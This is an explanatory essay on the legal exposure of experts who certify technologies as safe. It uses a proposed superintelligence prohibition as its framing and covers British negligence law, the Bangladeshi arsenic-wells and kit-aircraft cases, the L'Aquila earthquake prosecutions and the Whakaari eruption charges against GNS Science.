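# Accountability and legal exposure of scientists who certify a technology as safe

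## Certifying safety and the law that reaches certifiers

Many dangerous things come into use only after an expert has vouched for them, as engineers do for dams and inspectors do for aircraft. If the dam bursts or the aircraft crashes, the expert may be sued for damages, prosecuted, dismissed or publicly blamed. Courts developed the rules for such cases by dealing with fairly ordinary hazards, but a recent proposal about artificial intelligence raises the same problem for a technology that some of its developers consider a threat to human survival.

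On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, launched a public appeal about superintelligence (Bloomberg Law, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). The institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is "broad scientific consensus that ..." and strong public support for going ahead. More than 71,000 people have signed it. One signatory, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, said in the institute's announcement that the proposal is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a demand for adequate safety measures (Hardin, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, 2026).

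The statement does not specify who would judge whether its first condition, a scientific consensus, has been met. A survey could perhaps measure that consensus, but a government about to lift a prohibition would probably want named people to state that the condition holds. Their role would be similar to that of an aircraft inspector, and they would need to know exactly what they were inspecting. The statement's preamble describes superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, while the announcement uses "most", so a system could meet the announcement's description but not the preamble's.

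In an exchange reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* (2025), the policy writer Dean Ball wrote that he would have kept silent about a call never to build superintelligence. Waiting for proof of safety worried him more, because he could not see how existing research would continue under such a rule. Another participant replied that developers can prove safety before they build. Mowshowitz, who signed the statement, doubts that anyone could ever prove a superintelligence safe, and thinks that people can only reduce the risk to an acceptable level, as they do with most other things. If he is right, a panel would be certifying that the remaining risk is acceptable, and it could do this competently and still clear a system that later caused terrible harm.

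### Advising, certifying and deciding

Certifying a technology as safe means stating, in a form on which others will act, that it meets a safety standard. When a school installs a lift, for example, a metallurgist advises by examining the cable and giving evidence of how much wear it can take. An inspector then certifies the lift by signing a certificate that it meets the standard, and the head teacher decides to open it to pupils.

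The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, recommends that governments separate advisory from decision-making functions and define in advance the legal role and potential liability of everyone involved. The recommendation is part of a project for which the OECD interviewed more than 60 advisers, lawyers and decision-makers from 22 countries, according to *Lessons Learned from Recent Crises* (Sgard, 2014). Certifying fits awkwardly into this division, because an inspector who certifies a school lift does not decide whether to open it, but the head teacher would not open it without the inspector's signature.

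An inspector certifying a school lift can make two kinds of mistake. If she passes the lift and the cable snaps, she has given a false clearance by certifying as safe something that then does serious harm. If she fails a lift that would have run safely, she has made a false refusal, and a pupil in a wheelchair never reaches the upstairs classrooms. An accident exposes a false clearance, but a false refusal may never be discovered because nobody runs the lift.

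### How negligence law reaches an expert

The conviction of Italian scientists after the L'Aquila earthquake worried government scientists elsewhere, and British officials responded with a guide to the law, the Government Office for Science's *Scientific advice to government* (2014). It covers England and Wales and Scotland, assumes that the expert acted honestly, and leaves contracts aside. Most of it concerns negligence, the branch of law under which a person who has suffered harm through someone else's carelessness can claim compensation. A claimant has to establish five things:

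1. The expert owed the claimant a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable care not to harm that person or a class of persons to which he or she belongs.
2. The expert breached the duty.
3. The loss is of a type for which courts award compensation.
4. The breach caused the loss.
5. Loss of that type was a reasonably foreseeable result.

Claims against scientists tend to fail because the claimant cannot show that the scientist owed them a duty of care. In *Caparo v Dickman*, a 1990 case about the auditing of company accounts, the House of Lords, then the highest British court, set out three tests for such a duty. The expert must have been able to foresee the damage, and a far-fetched risk is not enough. The expert and claimant must have a close enough relationship, which the law calls "proximity". And it must be fair, just and reasonable to impose a duty. The Government Office for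 Science illustrates proximity with weather forecasting. Millions of people hear a forecast, and it is hard to see how the forecaster has a close relationship with any one of them. Forecasters failed to predict the hurricane that struck Britain in 1987, and no catastrophic liability followed.

The third test lets judges weigh public policy. They have resisted imposing duties on the police and social services in some cases because they worried about opening the "floodgates" to similar claims and encouraging defensive decisions, which protect the decision-maker from blame but are not the best for the people affected. The guide is now out of date on this point. In *Robinson v Chief Constable of West Yorkshire Police* (2018), the UK Supreme Court rejected the view that *Caparo* supplies a test for every claim. The case arose when officers making an arrest fell on a 76-year-old passer-by. The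 court held that courts should follow established principles where these give an answer, and should normally consider what is fair, just and reasonable only in novel cases. Certifying a superintelligence for the first time might well be a novel case, and the certifiers would then be less able to predict their liability than an aircraft inspector, who has precedents to go by.

Where a duty exists, the standard of care is the skill and care of a reasonably competent member of the same profession, rank and specialism. Being wrong is not in itself a breach. Where specialists disagree, an expert may follow a respected body of opinion, presumably even a minority one, if it is logically defensible. This rule is generous to certifiers in established fields. It is less clear how a court would apply it in a field with no settled methods, because the court would first have to decide who counts as a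 competent practitioner to compare the defendant with.

To decide causation, courts usually start by asking whether the damage would have happened "but for" the careless act. The 1987 storm, for example, would have blown the trees down whatever the forecasters had said. For a certifier, the answer depends largely on whether people would have used the technology anyway. A certificate that nobody needed, or that nobody read, is unlikely to count as a cause of the damage.

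The rules on types of loss give a certifier concerned only with avoiding lawsuits good reason to refuse clearance. Courts readily compensate bodily injury and property damage, which a false clearance tends to produce. A false refusal mostly costs somebody money, and "pure" economic loss, such as profits that a business never made, is generally not recoverable without a special relationship between the parties. For example, a business that lost money after a health and safety inspector took enforcement action against it could not recover. But in another case, a food safety officer threatened to close a guesthouse unless its owners carried out works, 90 per cent of which turned out to be unnecessary, and the court held both the officer and the council that employed him liable.

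### The wells and the aircraft

Two of the cases in the 2014 guide come close to the situation of a safety certifier, and they went opposite ways.

The first began with a public health programme. UNICEF, the World Bank and other organisations had installed more than four million shallow wells in rural Bangladesh so that people would not have to drink from ponds that spread disease. Much of the well water contained arsenic. According to InforMEA, a United Nations database of environmental law, between 35 and 77 million of the country's 125 million people were at risk. The British Geological Survey, part of the Natural Environment Research Council, had studied the efficiency of well designs in the country. Its geologists tested the water for several elements but not for arsenic.

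Binod Sutradhar, a villager with arsenic poisoning, sued the council. He argued that the geologists' report had led the health authorities to believe the water was safe, so they took no steps to protect him. According to *Poisoned Wells* (2005), a note in the *Cambridge Law Journal*, 699 other villagers had suffered the same harm, and it was reasonable and foreseeable that the authorities would take the report as reassurance. In 2006 the House of Lords agreed with the Court of Appeal that the claim was hopeless, so the case never went to a full trial.

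In *Sutradhar v Natural Environment Research Council* (2006), the court described the claim as "bound to fall at the proximity hurdle". The judges found no statement in the geologists' report that the water was fit to drink, and the court said the document "did not purport to be a certificate of the potability of drinking water". The report listed the elements tested, so anyone who read the list could see that arsenic was missing, and nobody had asked the geologists to check whether the water was drinkable. The claimant would also have had trouble with the standard of care, because the accepted view at the time was that groundwater did not need testing for arsenic. The Mail & Guardian reported a critic's complaint that the ruling left nobody responsible for the suffering of millions. The complaint has some force, but it concerns the whole water programme, and Sutradhar had sued only the people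 who did the survey.

In the second case, Collins assembled an aircraft from a kit. An inspector approved the construction and certified the aircraft as airworthy, and the Popular Flying Association then issued its certificate of fitness for flight. The propeller did not match the gearbox. The aircraft crashed and injured a passenger, Perrett, who sued Collins, the inspector and the association. According to the headnote in Lloyd's Law Reports (*Perrett v. Collins and Others*, 1998), the Court of Appeal had to decide whether the inspector and the association owed the passenger a duty of care. The court ruled that they did. The 2014 guide overstates this ruling when it describes the certifier as "liable", because a duty can exist without having been breached. The association was a private company using powers delegated by the Civil Aviation Authority, so the duty applied to a certifier outside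 the state.

*The Negligence Liability of Public Authorities*, a commentary on the aircraft case in *Lloyd's Maritime and Commercial Law Quarterly*, identifies the nature of the harm as the crucial consideration, because protecting health matters more than protecting wealth. That explains why Perrett did better than claimants who had only lost money, but not why he did better than Sutradhar, who was also physically ill. The difference seems to lie in control over the danger and closeness to the victim. Perrett's aircraft could not lawfully have taken off without the certificate, so the certifiers could have kept it on the ground by declining to sign, whereas the geologists had no power to close wells. According to Casemine's summary of *Sutradhar v. Natural Environment Research Council*, the Lords distinguished the aircraft case on this ground of control. The certifiers were also closer to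 the potential victims. Whoever passes an aircraft knows that any harm will fall on the few people who fly in it or happen to be underneath, while the geologists had no relationship with the population of a whole country.

Control and closeness support different conclusions in the case of superintelligence. If a panel's word really were enough to end a prohibition, the panel would have at least as much control as the aircraft inspector. But its potential victims would be everybody, so its relationship to them would be more like the weather forecaster's.

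Under more recent law, liability depends mostly on whether the defendant made things worse. In *Tindall v Chief Constable of Thames Valley Police* (2024), the UK Supreme Court compared what happened with what would have happened had the defendant done nothing. A person generally owes a duty not to make others worse off by creating a danger, but generally has no duty to rescue them from a danger that already exists. By that comparison, an aircraft certificate makes matters worse, because the aircraft could not fly without it. The judges also accepted that a person can make matters worse by putting off somebody else who would have helped, provided that he knew or ought to have known that he would have this effect. Sutradhar made a similar argument, that the geologists' report put the authorities off testing the wells. He would still have had to show that the geologists ought to have foreseen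 this, and the Lords had found nothing in the report to mislead a reader. Misleading information can create liability, as in a case the judges in *Tindall* cited, where a hospital receptionist told a man with a head injury that he would wait four or five hours, when a nurse would have examined him within thirty minutes. He went home and suffered permanent brain damage, and the hospital was liable.

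### When carelessness becomes a crime

Unlike damages, which compensate the injured person, a prosecution aims to punish. To convict a scientist of gross negligence manslaughter in England, the prosecutor must prove that the scientist breached a duty of care towards the person who died, under the ordinary principles of negligence. The jury must then decide whether the conduct was bad enough, given the risk of death, to be a crime. The maximum sentence is life imprisonment.

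Mere negligence is therefore not enough, since otherwise every fatal slip by a competent professional would be a homicide. A jury may think a lift inspector who misreads a gauge is merely careless, but it may well convict one who signs without opening the shaft, knowing that the cable is old. The test is nearly circular, because it amounts to asking whether the conduct was criminal enough to be a crime, and it gives experts little help in working out beforehand what would count. Scots law has no such sliding scale from civil to criminal negligence. Prosecutors there must show "an utter disregard" for the consequences, so the expert's attitude matters more than the size of the mistake.

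Lesser offences have a lower threshold. Under the Health and Safety at Work etc Act 1974, an employed scientist whose careless advice endangers other people can be fined. The Act places a separate, wide duty on self-employed people, who can be imprisoned for the most serious breaches. Outside experts who sit on a panel may well count as self-employed.

### Who bears the consequences

People who bring civil claims tend to sue the scientist's employer rather than the individual scientist, because the employer is liable for its staff's negligence and is more likely to have the money. The Government Office for Science advises scientists to check the scope of any indemnity, which is a promise by a government or employer to pay an expert's legal costs and damages. It also tells self-employed scientists that they must insure themselves. An expert with an indemnity can still be sued, whereas an immunity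 is a legal bar on suing or prosecuting.

Criminal punishment is much harder to pass on, because an employer cannot serve a prison sentence for its scientist. Institutions can also be criminally liable, but their exposure is milder. A corporate body convicted of manslaughter pays a fine, and the offence does not cover activities carried out in the exercise of an exclusively public function. Nobody can prosecute the Crown under the 1974 Act, but the Health and Safety Executive can censure it, and a finding of guilt goes on the public record.

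Experts can face professional and reputational consequences without a court case. An employer can dismiss an expert, a disciplinary body can end a career, and newspapers can assign blame long before a judge hears evidence. One proceeding also does not rule out another. In *Tindall*, a driver died on an icy road in March 2014 after police officers had attended an earlier accident there and left. The police complaints commission investigated, a disciplinary tribunal and an inquest followed, and the civil claim reached the Supreme Court ten years after the death. The claim failed because the officers had owed the driver no duty of care.

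The Office assures scientists who act honestly and with reasonable competence that they "have nothing to fear from the law of negligence". That is probably a fair prediction of how most civil cases will end. But an expert deciding whether to sign may worry less about the judgment than about the ten years of proceedings before it.

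## The L'Aquila trial

On 6 April 2009 an earthquake killed 309 people in and around L'Aquila, a city in a mountainous region of central Italy with a long record of earthquakes. In October 2012 a local court sentenced seven men, most of them professors or heads of institutes that study earthquakes, to six years in prison over what they had said and done the week before the earthquake. Prosecutors never accused them of failing to predict it, although outside Italy the case is known as one in which a court punished scientists for that failure. Some 4,000 people signed a petition to the Italian president against the prosecution, and the conviction prompted the OECD's project on scientific advice. Two higher courts later cleared six of the seven.

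### Four months of tremors

The first tremor, on 14 December 2008, had a magnitude of only 1.8. The shocks then became more frequent, with about fifty in January, at least sixty in February and more than a hundred in March, according to Crispi's *Disastri naturali e responsabilità penale* (2018). One on 30 March reached magnitude 4.1.

*Terremoto dell'Aquila e responsabilità penale* (Galluccio 2014), an analysis of the first judgment, describes a traditional rule in L'Aquila that people should leave a building as soon as the ground shakes and stay outside for hours, because a stronger shock may follow. Families had followed this rule all winter, sometimes running outdoors several times a day, and it had worn them out.

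A local technician, Giampaolo Giuliani, believed he could forecast strong earthquakes by measuring radon, a gas that seeps from the ground. On the morning of 29 March he telephoned the mayor of Sulmona, another town in the region, and told him a devastating earthquake was a few hours away. The mayor said afterwards he had not known whether to order an evacuation or pretend nothing was happening. Strangers claiming to be from the civil protection service drove around with loudspeakers spreading the same warning. People carried mattresses into the street, and priests emptied their churches.

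A magnitude 4 shock had shaken Sulmona that morning, but the devastating earthquake did not follow. Giuliani faced a criminal complaint for raising a false alarm until the authorities dropped it in December 2009. By then many people thought events had proved him right, but he had named a different town and a time eight days too early. A mayor who acted on his call would have evacuated Sulmona and presumably let residents return before the earthquake struck L'Aquila.

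On 30 March the regional civil protection office tried to calm people by announcing, with no scientific basis, that it expected no further shocks "of any intensity" around L'Aquila.

### A telephone call and a meeting

That evening Guido Bertolaso, who ran the national Civil Protection Department, phoned Daniela Stati, the regional politician responsible for civil protection. Investigators in Florence were tapping his phone for a corruption inquiry into contracts for a G8 summit, and a television channel broadcast the recording in January 2012, during the L'Aquila trial.

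Bertolaso told Stati that her staff must never announce that no more shocks were coming, "not even under torture", because a tremor two hours later would make them look like liars. He then said he was sending Italy's leading earthquake experts to L'Aquila for a meeting, which he described as "more of a media operation", to reassure people and silence "any imbecile" who was spreading alarm. He told her the experts would say that a hundred shocks of magnitude 4 were better than silence, because they released energy, and that the shock that did real damage would never come.

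This theory of energy release is wrong. By the formula seismologists use, it would take nearly 3,000 shocks of magnitude 4 to release as much energy as one of magnitude 6.3, so even a hundred would hardly reduce the danger.

The experts met on 31 March from half past six to half past seven in the evening. They came as members of the Major Risks Commission, which advises the Civil Protection Department. The seven who later stood trial were:

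- Franco Barberi, a volcanologist and the commission's acting president
- Enzo Boschi, president of the National Institute of Geophysics and Volcanology
- Giulio Selvaggi, director of the National Earthquake Centre
- Claudio Eva, a professor of earth physics
- Gian Michele Calvi, a professor of earthquake engineering
- Mauro Dolce, head of the Civil Protection Department's seismic risk office
- Bernardo De Bernardinis, deputy head of the department's technical and operational branch

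Stati and the mayor of L'Aquila also attended. Nobody made a full recording, so the courts had to rely on the minutes, a draft of them and the memories of those present. According to the minutes, published in Blitz Quotidiano's *Terremoto L'Aquila, verbale Commissione Grandi Rischi*, the experts thought it "improbable" that a shock like the one of 1703 would come soon, though they could not absolutely exclude it. They saw no reason to treat a series of small tremors as the forerunner of a large one, and believed that no earthquake prediction had a scientific basis.

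Shortly before the meeting, De Bernardinis told a local television station, TV Uno, that the tremors were normal for the area and that there was no danger. He said the scientific community kept confirming to him that the situation was favourable because energy was being released continuously. Local channels broadcast the interview, and national television and newspapers reported it. At the press conference after the meeting, he did not correct any of these statements and added that nobody expected a stronger shock for the time being.

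Two tremors hit the city on the night of 5 April, at 22:48 and 00:39. Neither was stronger than the one on 30 March, and this seemed to fit what De Bernardinis had said. Some people who had run outdoors during tremors all winter stayed in bed, and their houses collapsed when the magnitude 6.3 earthquake struck at 03:32.

### What the prosecutors alleged

In the charge, which opens the judgment (Tribunale di L'Aquila 2012), prosecutors alleged that the seven had made an "approximate, generic and ineffective" assessment of the risk and had given the authorities and the public incomplete, imprecise and contradictory information. They alleged that these failures caused the deaths of 37 named people and injuries to five more, and that all of them had stayed indoors solely because of what the experts did.

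The case did not include the other victims of the earthquake. Under their theory, the prosecutors had to show that each victim used to go outside after a shock and had stopped because of the reassurance.

Under Italian law, a person who causes a death through ordinary negligence, imprudence or lack of skill can be guilty of manslaughter. English law would have required the prosecutors to prove gross negligence, which is harder.

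The prosecutors thought it contradictory to say both that earthquakes cannot be predicted and that no prediction has any scientific foundation, although the two statements mean nearly the same thing. The list of statements in the charge also included several opinions that a competent seismologist could have defended. The two most reassuring statements on the list, that the tremors were normal and that there was no danger, came from an interview with De Bernardinis in which the other six defendants had not taken part.

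### October 2012: six years for everyone

Judge Marco Billi held 31 hearings and gave his verdict on 22 October 2012. He convicted all seven and sentenced each to six years.

 

De Bernardinis, who had told the public that there was no danger, received the same sentence as defendants who had given no interviews. Billi issued his 940-page reasons in January 2013.

Billi accepted that nobody can predict the date, place or strength of an earthquake, but he held that experts can foresee the risk of one and that the commission's job was to analyse that risk. His critics replied that nobody can foresee the damage from an event without foreseeing the event, and Crispi agrees with them. This objection seems to go too far, because a fire officer who cannot say when a nightclub will burn can still say that people will die if it burns while the exits are locked. Engineers likewise judge which buildings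 would collapse in an earthquake without knowing when one will happen.

The judgment is weaker on what the experts should have done differently. Billi took his standard of care from two articles of a 1992 law, which describe forecasting and prevention as tasks of the civil protection service but do not explain how to carry out a risk analysis. He appointed no independent experts to tell him what a competent seismologist could have concluded on 31 March, and instead relied partly on research the defendants had published years earlier. He treated all seven as knowing what the most expert among them knew, and held them all responsible for everything said.

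The judge also had to decide whether the defendants' statements had caused deaths. Italian lawyers call it "psychic causation" when a statement changes what a listener believes and the listener acts on the new belief. Under a 2002 ruling of the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest criminal court, a judge must establish such causal links through a scientific law or a reliable generalisation from common experience, and then check that the law or generalisation fits the facts of the case.

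For the scientific law, the prosecution relied on a cultural anthropologist. He presented the theory of "social representations", according to which people make sense of uncertain situations through ideas they share with others. He argued that institutions do much to shape these ideas, and that people give scientific information more authority than any other kind. Billi accepted the theory as a scientific law, though with a low degree of probability, and added that common experience would have led him to the same result.

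The theory could not really support Billi's reasoning. He needed a scientific law that indicated how often people give up their precautions after hearing an official reassurance, and nobody had such a figure. As Galluccio points out, the anthropologist had also based his account on testimony from the victims' relatives and friends, so the supposed law came from the same events it was meant to explain.

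Defence lawyers argued that the victims' free choice to stay indoors broke the chain of causation. Billi answered that the choice was not truly free, because it was based on poor information. Galluccio thinks he was right to reject the argument but gave the wrong reason. If a bank clerk tells robbers the combination of a safe, the robbers remain free to go home, yet the clerk has still contributed to the robbery. On her view, the truth of a message is relevant to the speaker's fault but not to causation. By this reasoning, a certifier whose statement was careful and well founded may still have caused deaths, and only the care taken would prevent a conviction.

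### November 2014: six acquittals

The appeal court acquitted the six scientists and engineers on 10 November 2014. It upheld De Bernardinis's conviction for some of the deaths and reduced his sentence to a suspended two-year term.

The judges first rejected collective guilt. They found, as Crispi recounts, that the gathering of 31 March was informal and not an official meeting of the Major Risks Commission, so each man answered only for what he himself had said. They also held that the 1992 law was too general to serve as a standard of care. A court could not use a statute to dictate how scientists evaluate evidence, so it had to ask whether each defendant had been careless in the ordinary sense.

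The judges then separated the scientific assessment from the information given to the public. They found no evidence that the experts could have reached a different assessment with the knowledge available in 2009. The experts' statements about short-term prediction were correct, and the judges did not consider them reassuring.

The Civil Protection Department was responsible for informing the public. The experts' invitation did not mention this task, and they thought they were advising officials. Barberi spoke to journalists after the meeting but said only that earthquakes cannot be predicted. Some listeners may have felt calmer because this undercut Giuliani's warning, but no witness named Barberi's words as a reason for staying at home.

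De Bernardinis had no such defence. He was not a seismologist, and he commented on the science before hearing from the seismologists. He also relied on a false theory to tell residents they were safe, when nobody could know this. The judges thought he should have realised that viewers would take his words for the commission's opinion and drop their precautions. A careful official would have listened to the experts first and then reported their views in a statement.

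On causation, the appeal court rejected the theory of social representations. Nobody had tested it in a way that could have proved it false, and it had no known error rate. The judges relied instead on a rule of common experience, that people tend to act on what public authorities tell them about a danger when science appears to support it. They then went through the victims one by one and asked three questions:

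1. Did this person find the message reassuring?
2. Was it decisive in the choice to stay indoors?
3. Had the person gone out, would he or she still have been outside at 3:32?

A woman who ran into the street after every shock until she saw the interview, and then stayed in bed, would meet the first two conditions, but a neighbour who never saw it would not. The judges acquitted De Bernardinis of each death where they had a reasonable doubt, and the victim's family lost its claim to damages in the criminal case.

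This method is much more convincing than Billi's, because it can draw on how each household behaved during months of tremors. The third question is still hard to answer. Nearly three hours passed between the second shock and the earthquake, and some of those who went out might well have gone back to bed. Crispi doubts that anyone can reconstruct such choices. He also notes that De Bernardinis said he was speaking as an operational official, and that an attentive viewer would have known that the experts had not yet met.

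Romolo Como, who argued for the prosecution, said he had expected lighter sentences but not that the court would place all the blame on De Bernardinis. A lawyer for the families called De Bernardinis the "only scapegoat", according to Blitz Quotidiano's *Terremoto L'Aquila, assolti i membri della Grandi Rischi*.

### November 2015: the Court of Cassation

The Court of Cassation confirmed both the acquittals and the conviction in November 2015, after ten hours of deliberation. It filed its reasons in judgment no. 12478 on 24 March 2016. Cavallo (2016) observes in *Qualche considerazione sulla sentenza di Appello* that about half of the text concerns De Bernardinis.

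The court judged De Bernardinis by the standard of a senior civil protection professional whose work includes telling the public about earthquake risk. He had to be open and scientifically accurate, and to use clear and unambiguous language. The standard did not require him to predict the earthquake, because the repeated shocks and the area's history were enough to warn him that people might die if they stopped taking precautions.

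The court applied a different standard to scientists. It accused the trial court of trying to put the process of acquiring knowledge in a "straitjacket", and held that intellectual inquiry must be completely free and that a scientist's responsibility to society begins when the results become public.

The British courts had made a similar distinction in the case of the Bangladeshi wells, where the geologists escaped liability partly because their report never stated that the water was fit to drink. In L'Aquila, the six experts had given advice, while De Bernardinis had come close to certifying that the city was safe. The Italian ruling is therefore less reassuring to certifiers than to researchers, because a panel that publishes a finding of safety takes the step at which, in the court's view, responsibility begins.

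The court followed the appeal judges on causation. It accepted that human behaviour is regular enough to support generalisations about what most people do, but it required evidence that the particular victim had behaved that way. It would not allow a conviction merely because a statement was dangerous in the abstract.

### The worst case

The Court of Cassation also had to address its own precedent, a 2010 ruling on the 1998 landslides in the southern Italian town of Sarno. The court had held that a careful person in a position of responsibility must consider every way the danger might develop and assume the most destructive. Past experience of milder events was no excuse unless there was knowledge that ruled out something worse.

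If the judges had applied the Sarno standard in L'Aquila, the experts would have struggled to defend themselves. They knew about the 1703 earthquake and had said they could not rule out another. The standard might have required them to call for an evacuation when the tremors began in December, and again whenever a series of small shocks occurred anywhere in the Apennines.

In 2016 the court called the duty to assume the worst imaginable scenario the "antithesis" of risk analysis. If experts always had to assume the worst, they would know which precaution to take before examining anything, and assessing the risk would be pointless. Notaro (2017), in *Colpa informativa e cautele autoprotettive*, welcomes this retreat, though he sees it more as a clarification than a complete reversal.

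Notaro doubts that the ruling goes far enough. Italian criminal lawyers distinguish rules of care, which tell people how to avoid a danger they can foresee, from precautionary rules, which tell them to act even though they do not know whether the danger is real. The court agreed that only breaches of rules of care can make someone guilty of a crime. But it also held that harm is foreseeable if it is a concrete possibility, and that the signs of it may be empirical, without scientific confirmation. Notaro argues that this allows precautionary rules to become a basis for criminal liability again. Where scientists disagree about what a series of tremors means, an official cannot tell which signs a court will later regard as warnings. He also asks how an official who knew less than seismologists could have foreseen the earthquake if they could not.

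A fairly good answer to that last question is that a person does not need to be able to forecast earthquakes to refrain from announcing that there is no danger. De Bernardinis made a positive claim without grounds, which is careless whatever the state of seismology. But manslaughter requires more than carelessness. The deaths must also have been foreseeable, and here the critics have a point. Crispi complains that the appeal judges treated an earthquake that nobody could rule out as one that De Bernardinis could foresee, although nobody could have predicted it either.

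The standard also affects what officials will say next time. Another contributor to the *Criminalia* round table in which Notaro's article appeared argues that it requires them to keep the public in a constant state of tension, so that people keep up their habits of self-protection. An official who wants to stay out of court has a reason to over-warn, since the complaint against Giuliani for a false alarm came to nothing, while De Bernardinis was sentenced to two years for a false reassurance. Yet false alarms also do harm, as the exhausted families of L'Aquila knew, and people who have fled from several may ignore the next warning.

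The judgments leave officials a legally safe course between alarm and reassurance. Barberi said that earthquakes cannot be predicted, and the courts acquitted him. An official who admits uncertainty and tells people to keep up their usual precautions should be equally safe. A certifier can less easily take this course, because a certificate that only reports uncertainty is of little use to someone who needs permission to proceed.

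Notaro would prefer not to treat such cases as homicide. He suggests lesser penalties, many of them administrative, for officials and experts who breach defined duties, whether or not a disaster follows. Experts might, for example, have to record their method, the information they used and how far the science was in dispute. Under such a scheme, De Bernardinis could have faced a modest penalty for his interview even if the tremors had died away, whereas under homicide law the gravity of his offence depended on an earthquake he could neither cause nor predict.

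### Was science on trial?

The scientists' defenders called the case a trial of science. Como, the prosecutor, rejected that description at the appeal, according to Blitz Quotidiano's *Terremoto L'Aquila*. The same outlet also called the label mistaken in *Terremoto L'Aquila, Cassazione conferma assoluzioni esperti*, saying that earthquake prediction was never the issue. In the opposing view, the case was about officials who carelessly reassured people.

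The second description fits the outcome well. The higher courts found nothing wrong with the science and upheld only the conviction of an official who had made an unfounded statement on television.

It fits the 2012 judgment less well. Billi found the scientific assessment superficial and on that basis convicted even men who had never spoken to the public, though he devoted much of his attention to reassurance and convicted no one for failing to predict an earthquake. He did not take independent scientific advice, and one critic cited by Crispi called the case a trial of science "without the science". Cavallo, a former researcher, reads the Court of Cassation's remark about the straitjacket as a hint that such a trial had been attempted. In February 2016 Billi told a newspaper that he would write the same judgment a thousand times over, and that disagreement between courts was a normal part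 of criminal justice.

Scientists elsewhere were therefore wrong about the charge but had some reason to be alarmed by the verdict. For more than two years, the only judgment in the case held that experts could go to prison for giving officials a scientific opinion that a judge considered too superficial. An expert deciding in 2013 whether to join a similar panel could not have known that the appeal court would disagree.

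### Bertolaso and the claims for damages

Neither description of the case accounts for Bertolaso. He had called the meeting, described it as a media operation and recited the theory of energy release a day before his deputy, De Bernardinis, repeated it on television. Prosecutors twice asked to drop the case against Bertolaso, and the victims' families objected each time. The general prosecutor's office then took over the case and sought a three-year prison sentence. In September 2016 a judge acquitted him but accepted that he had inspired the meeting (AGI, 2016). Of the two men, only De Bernardinis was convicted, although Bertolaso had planned the reassurance.

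The criminal courts held the Prime Minister's office liable alongside De Bernardinis because it had failed to supervise him properly, so the state bore part of the cost.

Families who went to the civil courts had mixed results. In October 2022 a judge found that victims of the earthquake were 30 per cent to blame for their own deaths, a decision still open to appeal (L'Indipendente, *Terremoto dell'Aquila, per il giudice le vittime sono morte al 30%*, 2022). Maria Grazia Piccinini, a lawyer, had lost her daughter Ilaria Rambaldi, a 25-year-old student whom prosecutors named as a victim in the original charge. Piccinini told reporters that the young people had gone to bed at two in the morning because they had heard that small shocks released energy. "The truth is that they were reassured," she said (VelvetMag, 2022).

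In 2024 the L'Aquila appeal court ruled that the Prime Minister's office was not liable for the deaths of seven students, as Il Sussidiario's *Sentenza choc terremoto L'Aquila* reported. The judges found that the students had stayed indoors by their own "incautious" choice, not because the Civil Protection Department had reassured them, according to L'Indipendente's *Terremoto dell'Aquila, nessun risarcimento per gli studenti morti* (2024).

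This ruling is legally compatible with the conviction of De Bernardinis for keeping people indoors, although the two look hard to reconcile. The criminal courts had required separate proof that his interview influenced each victim. That requirement is hard on the families of people who lived alone or among other students who also died, because a court can learn whether someone saw an interview and changed his habits only if a witness survives to describe it.

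## Earth scientists prosecuted in New Zealand, South Korea and Switzerland

Other countries besides Italy have prosecuted earth scientists after disasters, though none of these cases has so far sent a scientist to prison. New Zealand's workplace safety regulator charged a research institute after a volcanic eruption, and the institute pleaded guilty to a lesser charge about helicopter pilots. Swiss and South Korean prosecutors charged people who had worked on geothermal projects that set off earthquakes. A Swiss court acquitted the geologist Markus Häring. A South Korean court acquitted all five defendants in July 2026, but prosecutors have appealed.

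The L'Aquila defendants and New Zealand's volcanologists had talked about dangers they had no part in creating, but the geothermal engineers and researchers were accused of causing the earthquakes.

### Whakaari and GNS Science

Whakaari, or White Island, is a volcano off the coast of New Zealand's Bay of Plenty, and before 2019 tour companies regularly took visitors to its crater. When it erupted on 9 December 2019, 47 people were there and 22 of them died, according to RNZ's *GNS Science pleads guilty to Whakaari / White Island charges* (2023).

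GNS Science, a state-owned research institute, monitors the volcano around the clock and publishes alert levels and bulletins. Three weeks before the eruption, it raised the alert level from 1 to 2, on a scale that runs to 5. It warned in its bulletins that eruptions might be becoming more likely than normal, but also said that the current activity posed no direct hazard to visitors.

In November 2020 the regulator, WorkSafe, charged GNS and twelve other parties. Its main charge against GNS, the one that most resembled the L'Aquila case, alleged that the institute had failed to communicate the volcanic risk to the public adequately. GNS applied to have the charge dismissed, WorkSafe consented, and Judge Evangelos Thomas dismissed it on 6 October 2022 after a brief hearing (GNS Science, *Primary charge dismissed*, 2022). Because the charge never came to trial, no court decided whether the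 bulletins had been careless.

WorkSafe had brought a similar charge against the National Emergency Management Agency. According to the Rotorua Daily Post, WorkSafe alleged that the agency should have taken steps to reduce the danger, including telling the public about it. The agency always maintained that the Health and Safety at Work Act did not cover it. Thomas dismissed that charge too and ordered $40,000 in costs. The Bay of Plenty Times quoted him as warning that prosecutors must not "become impotent because they fear a costs award". He evidently thought that fear of consequences could make prosecutors defensive as well. The two dismissals suggest that the Act, which deals with risks arising from work, is poorly suited to organisations that inform the public about a natural hazard.

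The surviving charge against GNS concerned the pilots who flew its scientists to Whakaari by helicopter for fieldwork, not the tourists. GNS made 25 of these trips in 2019 alone, and the pilots had to wait on the island in case everyone needed to leave quickly. Before each trip, GNS assessed the risk and, where necessary, set zones that its staff could not enter. Thomas (2024) explained in *WorkSafe New Zealand v Institute of Geological Nuclear Sciences Limited* that these assessments went far beyond what GNS published, but that GNS had no formal process for sharing them with the pilots. A pilot might therefore have waited in an area that GNS had ruled out for its own scientists.

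Scientists and pilots talked informally before or during trips. GNS accepted that these conversations had probably not always covered the full risk, and nobody kept a record of them. After a near miss at another volcanic area in 2012, consultants recommended that GNS carry out risk assessments for its helicopter pilots. GNS did not think separate assessments were necessary for Whakaari.

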